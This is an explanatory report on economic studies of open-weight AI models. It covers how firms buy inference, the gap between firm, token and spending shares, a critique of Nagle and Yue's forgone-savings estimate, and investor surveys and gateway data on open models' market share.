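# Economic studies of open-weight AI models: how much firms use them and what they save

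## How firms buy AI models, and how use and value are measured

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model themselves. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run only on computers belonging to their makers or licensed partners, and customers pay to send them requests. Open models usually cost much less to use, so economists, investors and industry bodies have tried to measure how many firms use them and what that use is worth. Their figures differ widely, partly because they count different things and partly because outsiders cannot see much of the use of open models.

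### Open weights and open source

A model's trained parameters are called "weights", and its maker may publish them without publishing anything else. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, reserves the term "open source AI" for systems whose makers release the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data they can legally share. The makers must describe in detail any data they can't legally share.

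Hardly any commercially important model meets the standard for open source AI. In May, the G7 countries' digital ministers adopted a similar scale of openness (G7, 2026), which separates open weights under an open source licence from weights whose licence restricts their use, for example by barring some commercial purposes. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 40 downloadable models on this scale. Half had open source licences and the rest had restrictive ones, but none met the standard for open source AI.

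A firm that only wants cheaper computing can manage without a model's training data, so economic studies define open models by their weights. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counts a model as open if its weights are open, even if its maker withholds everything else. (Frank Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open source projects; Daniel Yue is at Georgia Tech.) *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-source" for what this report calls "open-weight".

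### Where a firm gets a model

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Sellers measure it in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. Input tokens, which the customer sends, usually cost less than output tokens, which the model writes. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.

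A firm can download an open model, most often from the website Hugging Face, and run it on its own machines. It then pays no fee per token, but it does pay for chips, electricity and the engineers who keep the system working, and these costs are considerable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models and 23% named the complexity of deploying them.

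Firms can instead rent access to open models. Inference providers such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras, as well as the large cloud companies, run the models on their own hardware and charge by the token. In an MIT Sloan article, Nagle compares inference providers with Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free Linux operating system, because the customer gets the benefit of open software while the vendor takes on the risk of breakdowns and security failures.

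A firm can also use a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models and providers through a single connection. OpenRouter, the gateway economists have studied most, offered more than 500 models from over 60 providers in November 2025. It charges the providers' prices and earns its money from a 5.5% fee on the credit customers buy. Researchers value its records because they cover both open and closed models, whereas a provider such as Together AI sees only its customers' use of open models, and OpenAI sees only the use of its own models.

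### Why the price of an open model tends to fall

Any company with enough chips may sell inference on an open model. The weights are the same everywhere, so a seller who charges much more than the computing costs risks losing customers to one who charges less. Nobody can undercut the maker of a closed model in this way. Nagle and Yue found 16 providers selling the open model DeepSeek-V3 and five outlets selling Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4. All five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

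Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the new providers sold open models. In a typical week, providers changed 5.5% of their prices for open models and 1.8% of their prices for closed ones. Weighted by use, the shares were 10.5% and 0.9%. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with equal scores on standard tests.

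Competition between sellers probably does not explain all of that gap. The price of a closed model has to help pay for training it, whereas providers of an open model get the trained model free. Many open models also have no competing sellers. In late 2025, 137 of those on OpenRouter had a single provider and only 14 had ten or more. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more providers tended to have lower prices, but the correlation between the number of providers and the logarithm of the price was weak (−0.23).

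Providers of the same open model also charge different prices. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to competing providers of six open models. Prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive providers were reliably faster (the median correlation between price and response time was −0.61) but hardly any more accurate (+0.05). On a short mathematics test, the accuracy of one small Llama model ranged from 56% to 85% depending on the provider. Providers make different technical choices, such as how much to compress the weights, and buyers cannot tell from the price how those choices affect performance. The lowest listed price for an open model, which Nagle and Yue use in their main analysis, may therefore belong to a worse version of it. They report that their results also hold with the median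 price.

### Firm share, token share and spend share

Studies of how much firms use open models report one of three quantities. Firm share is the percentage of firms that use open models at all. Token share is open models' percentage of all tokens processed, and spend share is their percentage of all money spent on models.

Suppose a market has ten firms. All ten use closed models, and six also use open models. In one month they buy 70 billion tokens from closed models at $2 per million and 30 billion from open models at $0.25 per million.

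| Measure | Calculation | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm share | 6 of 10 firms | 60% |
| Token share | 30 billion of 100 billion tokens | 30% |
| Spend share | $7,500 of $147,500 | 5% |

All three figures are correct, and a headline writer could call any of them "the market share of open models". The invented prices are close to the real averages for the summer of 2025. Nagle and Yue put those averages at $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. In their data, open models accounted for about a fifth of the tokens and 4% of the revenue.

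If one of the four remaining firms starts running an open model on its own machines and processes 50 billion tokens a month there, open models handle 80 billion of 150 billion tokens, or 53%. A gateway's records still show 30%, because the new tokens never pass through it. Spend share stays at 5%, because the firm pays a chip maker and its own staff instead of buying tokens. Firm share rises to 70%, but only if the survey reaches someone at the firm who knows about the model.

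For this reason, Nagle and Yue call complete measurement of open-model use nearly impossible. Download counts do not measure use, because a firm may download a model once and run it a million times or not at all.

The share of firms using a model counts a weekend's trial the same as a system that serves every customer. This matters because Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models sent more than 90% of their use to one of them. The shares for open and closed models can also add up to more than 100%, since a firm can use both. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, because half used both.

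Token share depends on whose tokens the researcher can see. Large firms often contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a gateway's records omit their traffic. The records also omit chatbot subscriptions and open models that firms run themselves. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies that build apps, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent traffic. OpenRouter is also small beside the big clouds, having handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in one quarter of that year. Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose a gateway are more willing than most to try open models, so its records probably overstate the open share. That is a reasonable guess, but they have no count of self-run use to check it against.

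Open models' share of spending shows who earns the money in this market, but it is a poor measure of how much work the models do. When open models get cheaper, their share of spending falls even if they do the same amount of work, so a low share may reflect low use or low prices.

### Putting a value on something free to copy

Economists usually value a product's sales by multiplying price by quantity. This gives zero for something anyone may copy without paying, so researchers have used two other methods.

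Replacement cost is what users would have to pay if a free product did not exist. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou applied the idea to open source software in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper of January 2024. According to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, they counted the lines of code in each program, used a model called COCOMO II to convert lines into hours of work, and priced the hours at programmers' wages in different countries. Their supply-side value, the cost of rewriting all the software once, was $4.15 billion. heise online's *Harvard study* explains their demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, as what companies would pay if each had to develop every program it uses for itself. According to the technology news site The Stack, the researchers concluded that firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now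 if open source did not exist.

The demand-side figure of $8.8 trillion is about 2,000 times the supply-side one because it assumes that every firm would replace the programs on its own. Without open source, a company would more likely write a program once and sell it to thousands of customers, at a total cost between the two figures. The demand-side figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the cost of replacing the programs in the study, although the study left out operating systems, which would have added to it. In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), the programmer Chad Whitacre calls the paper "fundamentally flawed" and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored the research.

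The calculation is easier for AI models because substitutes are already on sale. Nagle and Yue ask what users of open models would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that performs at least as well. In the invented market above, if that model cost $0.50 per million tokens, the 30 billion open tokens would cost $7,500 more. For the real market in 2025, their estimate is between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

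Forgone savings are what users of closed models could have saved by switching to open ones. Nagle and Yue count only switches from "observably dominated" models, which are closed models that cost more and score lower on a benchmark (a standard test) than some open model available at the time. If 40 billion of the 70 billion closed tokens in the example went to dominated models, and the better open ones cost $0.25 per million tokens, the forgone savings would be $70,000, almost half of all spending. For the real market, they estimate forgone savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

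At constant prices, replacement cost grows as firms take up open models, while forgone savings shrink because fewer dominated purchases remain. A large figure for forgone savings therefore measures how little firms use open models, given those models' prices and test scores. The estimate also rests on the assumption that buyers care only about price and test scores. If a firm pays more for a closed model because it trusts the supplier, or because switching would mean rebuilding its software, the difference is counted as waste. Nagle and Yue accept this and describe their figure as the implicit value that users place on whatever the data leave out.

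Both methods miss some benefits of open models. Firms train these models further to suit their own needs, and researchers learn from them. Cheap open models may also hold down the prices of closed ones, which would benefit even customers who have never used an open model.

### How little direct research there is

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for a Brussels think tank, found few specific studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models and used estimates for open science and open source software instead. Only a few more studies have appeared since. Besides Nagle and Yue's paper, Demirer and colleagues cover the whole market for inference and treat open models as one part of it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines how US government bond yields move around the release of open and closed models, which relates to investors'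 expectations rather than what firms use or save. The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7, draws partly on other people's research.

Several of these sources also have ties to OpenRouter, so they are not fully independent of each other. Nagle and Yue take all their usage data from OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues take most of theirs from it and use Azure's records as a check. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures, which publish surveys of which models companies buy, have both invested in OpenRouter.

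## Nagle and Yue's estimate of forgone savings

The $24.8 billion figure comes from a draft that Nagle and Yue dated 18 November 2025. They started from about $49 million of spending on OpenRouter during 14 weeks of that summer and scaled it up to the whole market for a year. Nagle is Advising Chief Economist at the Linux Foundation, according to the author's note in his *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*. The draft names the foundation on its first page.

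### Use, prices and test scores

From May to September 2025, Nagle and Yue recorded how many tokens customers sent to and received from each model on OpenRouter each day, which companies sold the model, and what each charged. They calculated revenue by multiplying tokens by the lowest listed price. They then looked up the models' scores on four benchmarks. GPQA consists of PhD-level science questions, MMLU Pro covers 14 subjects, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming competitions. LM Arena rates models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote.

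In an average week, open models accounted for 20.7% of the tokens and 4.2% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost 15.7% as much as closed models and scored 89.6% as high on GPQA. In one September week, Anthropic earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, earned $76,000.

Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. For each week, they found the best closed model and counted the weeks until an open model equalled its score. On GPQA, the average wait fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. By then, a firm could usually get the same score from an open model as from the best closed model of three or four months earlier.

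### The regression

Open models might have few users simply because many of them are weak. To allow for this, Nagle and Yue fitted the following equation to models in use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = βP × log(price) + βB × benchmark scores + βO × open + error

The coefficient βO measures how much less an open model is used than a closed one with the same price and scores. Nagle and Yue report values from −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient of −1.0 multiplies use by e^−1.0, or 0.37, which is 63% less. A coefficient of −2.1 means 88% less.

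The result is weaker than that range suggests. In three versions of the analysis, Nagle and Yue let price and test scores affect open and closed models differently. The coefficients shrank to between −0.93 and −1.30, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. These versions included only 82 to 127 models, which may have been too few to detect an effect.

Nagle and Yue say the regression does not show that openness causes low use, because open and closed models also differ in brand, reliability and much else. The regression also counts every model equally, so if dozens of similar open models share the same customers, each will have few users even when open models as a group are popular.

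### The simulation

The savings estimate does not depend on the regression. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model with a higher score on a given benchmark and a lower price. If they found none, they left the closed model's usage unchanged. If they found several, they picked one by highest score, lowest price or best ratio of score to price. They then reassigned all of the closed model's tokens to the replacement and added up the differences in cost. They did this for each combination of the three selection rules and four benchmarks, which gave twelve estimates.

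Their main example is OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million tokens, against $0.18 for Alibaba's open Qwen 235B. Qwen also scored higher on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and LiveCodeBench (0.52 to 0.46). GPT-4.1 was therefore observably dominated on both, yet it was used far more than Qwen. A firm sending 10 billion tokens a month to GPT-4.1 would pay $20,000, compared with $1,800 at Qwen's price, and the simulation would count the $18,200 difference as forgone savings.

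On average across the twelve results, 92% of closed models were dominated, and those models accounted for 79% of closed tokens. Moving those tokens cut the average price from $1.72 to $0.50 per million and raised average scores by 14%. The price cuts ranged from 57% to 85%, and Nagle and Yue's central estimate of the saving was 70.6% of spending.

Any improvement in score counts, however small. Under the lowest-price rule, the average LM Arena rating rose by only 11 points. When two models are 11 points apart, people prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 52% of the time.

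Nagle and Yue also assume in their simulation that customers would buy the same number of tokens at the lower price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider of a model cuts its price by 1%, use of that provider's version rises by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase probably comes from customers switching from rival providers, but customers paying 70% less per token would probably still buy more tokens, so their bills would fall by less than in the simulation.

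### From OpenRouter to the whole market

Spending of $49 million in 14 weeks comes to $182 million a year, and 70.6% of that is $128 million. To get from there to billions, Nagle and Yue needed the size of the whole market. They prefer an estimate built on a July 2025 report by Menlo Ventures (2025), which put spending on model APIs at $8.4 billion, up from $3.5 billion. (An API is the connection through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model.)

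Nagle and Yue treated $3.5 billion as firms' total spending for 2024 and $8.4 billion as the total for the first half of 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to the two numbers. On this curve, spending grows tenfold in a year. It totals $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the whole year, and reaches an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of December. In an appendix, they also fitted a straight line and a power-law curve to the same numbers, which gave much lower totals. The straight line can't be right because it makes spending negative in early 2024, but the power-law curve doesn't have this problem.

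| Basis for the 2025 market | Market size | Savings at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Google's token count | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Menlo's July figure, exponential curve | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Menlo's July figure, power-law curve | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Menlo's July figure, straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
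| Menlo's December total for 2025 | $12.5 billion | $8.8 billion |

How the $8.4 billion is interpreted matters more than the choice of curve. Menlo Ventures never called it a half-year total. It reported that spending had "more than doubled" from $3.5 billion, an annual figure, and that comparison makes sense only if $8.4 billion is also an annual rate. Demirer and colleagues also read it as the level spending had reached by mid-year.

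Menlo's next report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put API spending for the whole of 2025 at $12.5 billion. Firms almost certainly had not spent $8.4 billion of that by June, because their spending would then have had to fall by half in the rest of a boom year. Nagle and Yue could not have used the report, which appeared three weeks after the date on their draft. Replacing their spending total with Menlo's $12.5 billion reduces forgone savings to $8.8 billion, about a third of the published figure.

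The inputs for OpenAI also imply a market much smaller than $60.4 billion. Nagle and Yue put OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025 at $10 billion to $12 billion a year and attribute a fifth of it, $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion, to the API. Menlo Ventures estimated OpenAI's share of enterprise use at a quarter, which implies a market of roughly $8 billion to $10 billion a year. In a market of $60.4 billion, OpenAI's API would have had a share of less than 4%. The $60.4 billion figure is so high because OpenAI's sales through OpenRouter were tiny compared with its direct sales.

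The forgone savings could still have exceeded $8.8 billion. The $12.5 billion market estimate excludes models served by cloud companies and inference providers, and Menlo surveyed only US enterprises for it. The true market was probably larger, though a market three times as large seems implausible.

Nagle and Yue call their estimate conservative because firms outside OpenRouter probably use open models less and so have more to save. But closed models accounted for about 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, so even if no firm used open models, the estimate would rise by only a few per cent.

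The mix of closed models may matter more. In the September week mentioned above, Anthropic earned nearly two thirds of closed-model revenue on OpenRouter, whereas Tully and colleagues estimated its share of enterprise spending at 40%. If firms elsewhere bought more of the cheaper closed models, they would have saved less by switching to open models.

### Were the replacements as good?

Nagle and Yue use one benchmark at a time to decide whether an open model dominates a closed one. A closed model that scores below an open one on science questions may still be better at programming, and the simulation moves its programming customers to the open model anyway. The share of closed-model tokens that went to dominated models ranged from 71% when judged by GPQA to 87% when judged by LiveCodeBench. The share would be lower if the replacement had to outscore the closed model on all four benchmarks,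 but they do not report that figure.

LiveCodeBench is also a poor guide to the programming that firms pay for. Its problems are short, self-contained puzzles. Coding agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps, must navigate a large body of existing code, change several files and run tests. Nagle and Yue mention the difference in a footnote, but it affects the result a great deal because programming makes up so much of OpenRouter's traffic and Claude Sonnet 4 is among the dominated models.

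Comparing token prices can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* (July 2026), Gaba, Mathur and colleagues tested models on real code changes that engineers at the data company Databricks had made. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as its Sonnet 5. But Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens, so an average task cost $2.09 with Sonnet and $1.94 with Opus. Sonnet also completed fewer tasks (81% against 87%).

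In the same test, the open model GLM 5.2 was statistically level with Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task, a saving of 34%. That is about half the saving rate in the simulation. In some cases, running the same model through a different coding tool more than doubled the cost. Databricks sells access to both open and closed models, so it gains when customers mix them.

Discounts for repeated text also complicate the comparison. An agent resends much of the same text with each request, and sellers charge less for text the model has recently processed. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 but $0.20 per million for tokens it has recently processed and stored, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Nagle and Yue price every input token at the full rate, so they probably overstate what users of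 closed models paid.

### Savings from cheaper closed models

Nagle and Yue's replacement-cost estimate is $350 million to $1.23 billion. Moving users of open models to the cheapest closed equivalents raised total spending on OpenRouter by only 1.0% to 3.5%, and they applied those rates to a market of $35.1 billion. With Menlo's market figure of $12.5 billion, the estimate would be about $125 million to $440 million. In discussing the estimate, Nagle and Yue concede that a firm overpaying for one closed model may be able to save money by switching to a cheaper closed model instead of an open one.

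Open models accounted for 4.2% of revenue, so an increase of 1.0% to 3.5% of total revenue means their users would have paid roughly a quarter to four fifths more. That is far less than the sixfold difference between average prices. Cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, were close substitutes for many of the open models people used. Users of closed models could therefore probably have obtained much of the forgone saving by switching to cheaper closed models, though Nagle and Yue do not say how much.

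Databricks' coding test shows how large such savings can be. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports results from November 2026 in which two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 89.1% of tasks. The average task cost $0.05 with Luna and $1.62 with Opus. A firm switching from Opus to Luna would save 97%, but Nagle and Yue's method would attribute none of that saving to closed models. If an open model also outperformed Opus at a lower price, the method would count the saving from switching to it as value that only open models could have provided.

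### Why buyers stayed with closed models

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons in two groups. The first is buyer preferences that researchers can't observe. Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, switching may be expensive, and a large supplier can be held to account when something goes wrong. The second is information frictions. Some buyers don't know that better models have appeared, some choose a well-known brand because nobody will blame them for it, and some wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

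Only the savings lost to information frictions are wasted. The paper can't separate these from the other forgone savings, so even a correct total would not show how much firms could gain by switching. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle calls switching costs a valid concern, and the article notes that the estimate leaves them out.

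Other evidence supports both kinds of explanation. Menlo Ventures found that in the past year 66% of firms had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and only 11% had changed supplier. It concluded that buyers choose performance over price, though habit would produce the same pattern. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Some of the security worries are surely justified, and others rest on the misconceptions Nagle describes.

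Demirer and colleagues found much the same pattern in the same market but drew a more cautious conclusion. Open models cost 90% less than closed models with equal test scores, a figure repeated in a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. They take this to mean that open and closed models differ in ways that test scores do not capture, and they do not estimate the monetary value of the difference. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it drew users mainly from older Sonnet models, which suggests that customers did not regard other companies' models as close substitutes. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell both open and closed models.

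### Prices and quality in late 2026

By September 2026 the best open model was closer to the best closed one in both quality and price. Mozilla put it three points behind on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 60% of the price. That 40% discount is much smaller than the 2025 average of 84%. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price.

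Smaller open models remain very cheap. On Databricks, GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.10 per million tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Databricks*, which averages input and output prices. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

The quality gap between the best closed and best open models depends heavily on the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several parts of its index with harder tests, many with questions or answers that developers cannot see. The gap went from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Kimi's maker had not yet released the model's weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32.

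Whether an open model dominates Opus 5.5 would depend on which of two coding tests from the same few weeks was used. On Databricks' tasks, the open models GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 each completed 93.1%, more than Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 passed 46% of tasks and no open model passed more than 28%. Nagle and Yue's method would count much of the spending on Opus 5.5 as forgone savings using Databricks' results, but none of it using FrontierCode's.

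## The share held by open models: investor surveys and gateway traffic

In the summer of 2025, open models handled about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, the gateway Nagle and Yue based their estimate on. Surveys of business buyers that year found a lower share. The sources differed much more by the autumn of 2026, when Menlo Ventures reported that open models accounted for 19% of enterprise use and the web hosting company Vercel recorded them handling more than 70% of the tokens on its gateway.

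### Menlo Ventures' surveys

Menlo Ventures' figure for the open share fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in July 2025 and 11% that December, then returned to 19% in November 2026. The survey's editions are not strictly comparable. For the July 2025 figure, Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Respondents estimated how much of their AI workload ran on each model, and Menlo gave larger applications more weight. In a yes-or-no poll of 150 people, a result of 13% has a margin of error of about five points, so the drop to 11% could easily be chance.

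For the December edition, Tully and colleagues put the same kind of question to 495 decision-makers at US enterprises but presented the answers as approximate shares of spending. Reading the answers that way is doubtful, because the same workload usually costs much less on an open model. Menlo seems to have since stopped doing so. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) gives the 11% as a share of usage and says open models' share of spending "remains" 4%. If all four figures are shares of usage, open models' share fell for a year and then recovered, with little effect on their share of spending.

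Menlo gave several reasons for the decline in 2025. Open models trailed the best closed ones by nine to twelve months and were hard to deploy, and many of the best new ones came from Chinese companies whose APIs large firms were reluctant to use. Chinese models made up only 1% of enterprise API use that December. Meta had not put out a major new release of Llama, the open model enterprises used most, since April. Nagle and Yue measured a lag of only about three months, but they used a science test, and buyers may have been judging something else.

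Only 11% of teams in the July survey had changed supplier in the previous year, and another 23% had not changed model at all. In Menlo's 2024 edition, quoted by Willison (2024), 44% of organisations named price as a reason for moving to a new model and 42% named performance. These figures fit poorly with Menlo's view that buyers choose performance over price.

### What large companies told a16z

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asks executives at large companies what they prefer and plan as well as what they use. In early 2024, Wang and Xu surveyed 70 of these executives and interviewed dozens more for *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (2024). They estimated that closed models had held 80% to 90% of the market in 2023. Yet 46% of respondents preferred open models, and some firms were aiming for an even split. Respondents valued open models mainly for control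 over data and the ability to customise them, and ranked cost below both.

A year later, Wang, Xu and colleagues surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025). The largest firms used open models more than smaller ones did. They were more likely to want a model on their own premises, for security and compliance, and to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). But most firms found fine-tuning less worthwhile than before, because newer models could take in long instructions and examples with each request. Some customers had also moved to cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 3% of firms had DeepSeek in production, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3.

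*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports on a survey of 100 executives from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Over a third preferred closed models, a preference that had grown steadily since March 2024. The executives cited how fast model quality was changing, a shortage of in-house AI staff, and data security. Two years earlier, data security had been a reason to choose open models. Since then, the share of firms comfortable with getting models directly from their makers had doubled to about 80%.

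The executives also said the total costs of using open and closed models were converging. Since open tokens were about 90% cheaper at equal test scores, this can only be true if staff and infrastructure costs offset most of the savings, or if the executives were comparing open models with cheap closed ones.

In 2024 some firms planned an even split between open and closed models, but later surveys did not find one. Those plans were conditional. Nearly 60% of the leaders interviewed were interested in using more open models, or switching to them, once fine-tuned versions roughly matched closed models. By 2026 many buyers either thought that open models had not caught up or no longer wanted to fine-tune them.

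### Traffic through the gateways

Gateways record what customers send, so their figures do not depend on what an executive knows or intends. On OpenRouter, the open share held steady in late 2025 while total traffic grew fast, according to Tunguz (2025), a venture investor who analyses the gateway's public data. The 69% open share often quoted for mid-2026 comes from *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). It covers a single week and counts only the tokens that Tunguz could assign to a named open or closed model. Use of open models jumped whenever developers rushed to test a new release, so that week may be unusual. The general level is still plausible, because Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts Chinese labs alone at more than half of OpenRouter's usage.

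Vercel publishes the open models' share of its gateway's tokens every month. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) reports a rise from 11% in April to 29% in June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives 36% for July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives 56% for August. It also gives 13% for April instead of 11%, so Vercel has revised its figures, and a change in counting may explain part of the jump after July. In October, *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026) reported a share above 70%.

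On Databricks' Unity Gateway, open models' share of tokens reportedly rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts itself, but customers can also use the gateway to reach outside model makers. If they mostly use those connections for closed models, the open share of all tokens sent through the gateway is lower than 30.9%.

The three gateways serve different customers, which probably explains much of the difference in their open-model shares. OpenRouter attracts startups and independent developers, Vercel hosts web applications, and Databricks sells to established companies. The open share rose steeply on all three, so the rise is unlikely to be specific to one customer base.

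### Customers, tokens and money on Vercel

In June 2026, roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production. Open models processed 29% of tokens on the gateway and accounted for just under 4% of spending.

Vercel's one-in-eight figure includes open models from any provider, but its token and spending shares include only four Chinese labs that sell their own models through the gateway (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). These shares understate open use because they leave out other open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DeepSeek accounted for 22.6 of the 29 percentage points. Either a few enterprise customers were sending it very large volumes, or much of DeepSeek's traffic came from customers that Vercel does not class as enterprises.

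Payment records show an even lower share of firms. The business payments company Ramp reports in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) that 5.8% of its customers that bought AI in June paid for a platform offering many models, including open ones. The share rose to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp calls this an imperfect proxy for open-model use. Some of these firms may use the platforms only for closed models, and firms that run open models on their own machines are not counted. Mozilla's figure of 79% is much higher partly because it counts individual developers, whose trials appear in Ramp's records only if their firm pays a platform for them.

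The token and spending shares can be combined to give the relative price of open tokens. Suppose customers buy T tokens for S dollars, and open models have a share t of the tokens and s of the spending. The average open token then costs sS/tT and the average closed token costs (1 − s)S/(1 − t)T. Dividing the first by the second gives:

relative price = (s/t) / ((1 − s)/(1 − t))

For June, this ratio is (0.04/0.29) / (0.96/0.71), or 0.10. Open models' true share of spending was slightly below 4%, so an open token cost at most a tenth as much as a closed one. Nagle and Yue's shares for 2025 give a ratio of about a sixth, close to the 15.7% they calculated from prices.

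| Source and period | Open share of use | Open share of spending | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, summer 2025 | 20.7% | 4.2% | 17% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | at most 10% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | 19% | 4% | 18% |

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) also reports the August shares. Menlo's 19% may be a share of workloads rather than tokens, which would make its relative price less exact.

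The relative price compares the open and closed tokens that customers bought, which they may have used for quite different jobs, so a ratio of 10% does not mean that a firm would save 90% by switching. The ratio also changes when customers choose different open models. It rose in July because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, became popular. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending that month. Vercel values all tokens at list price, so the ratio does not reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate.

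### Who was counted, and who did the counting

Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) both hold stakes in OpenRouter. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, and a16z in OpenAI, as each discloses in its reports. a16z led a funding round for Mistral, a French company that makes open models, a few months before its 2024 survey found enthusiasm for such models. Sina's *人们用AI在做什么？* (2026) describes a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that a16z and OpenRouter published together.

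Each investor's survey gives the largest share to a company that the investor has backed. In December 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%. A month later, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of their respondents' spending at about 56%. The difference may come from the samples. Wang and colleagues surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding startups, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models. They also warn that they did not choose participants at random and may have reached firms unusually advanced in AI. Because the two surveys differ by a factor of two even on OpenAI, the best-known supplier, their figures for open models could be just as inaccurate.

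The gateways earn money when customers use many models. Vercel tells readers that they need models from at least three labs to have the best one for every kind of output, and Databricks' index links to a company article that makes the business case for open models on its platform. OpenRouter, however, charges a percentage of what customers spend, so it earns less per token when they move to cheap models, as Sacra points out. These interests probably affect which figures the companies publish and put in headlines more than they affect the counts themselves.

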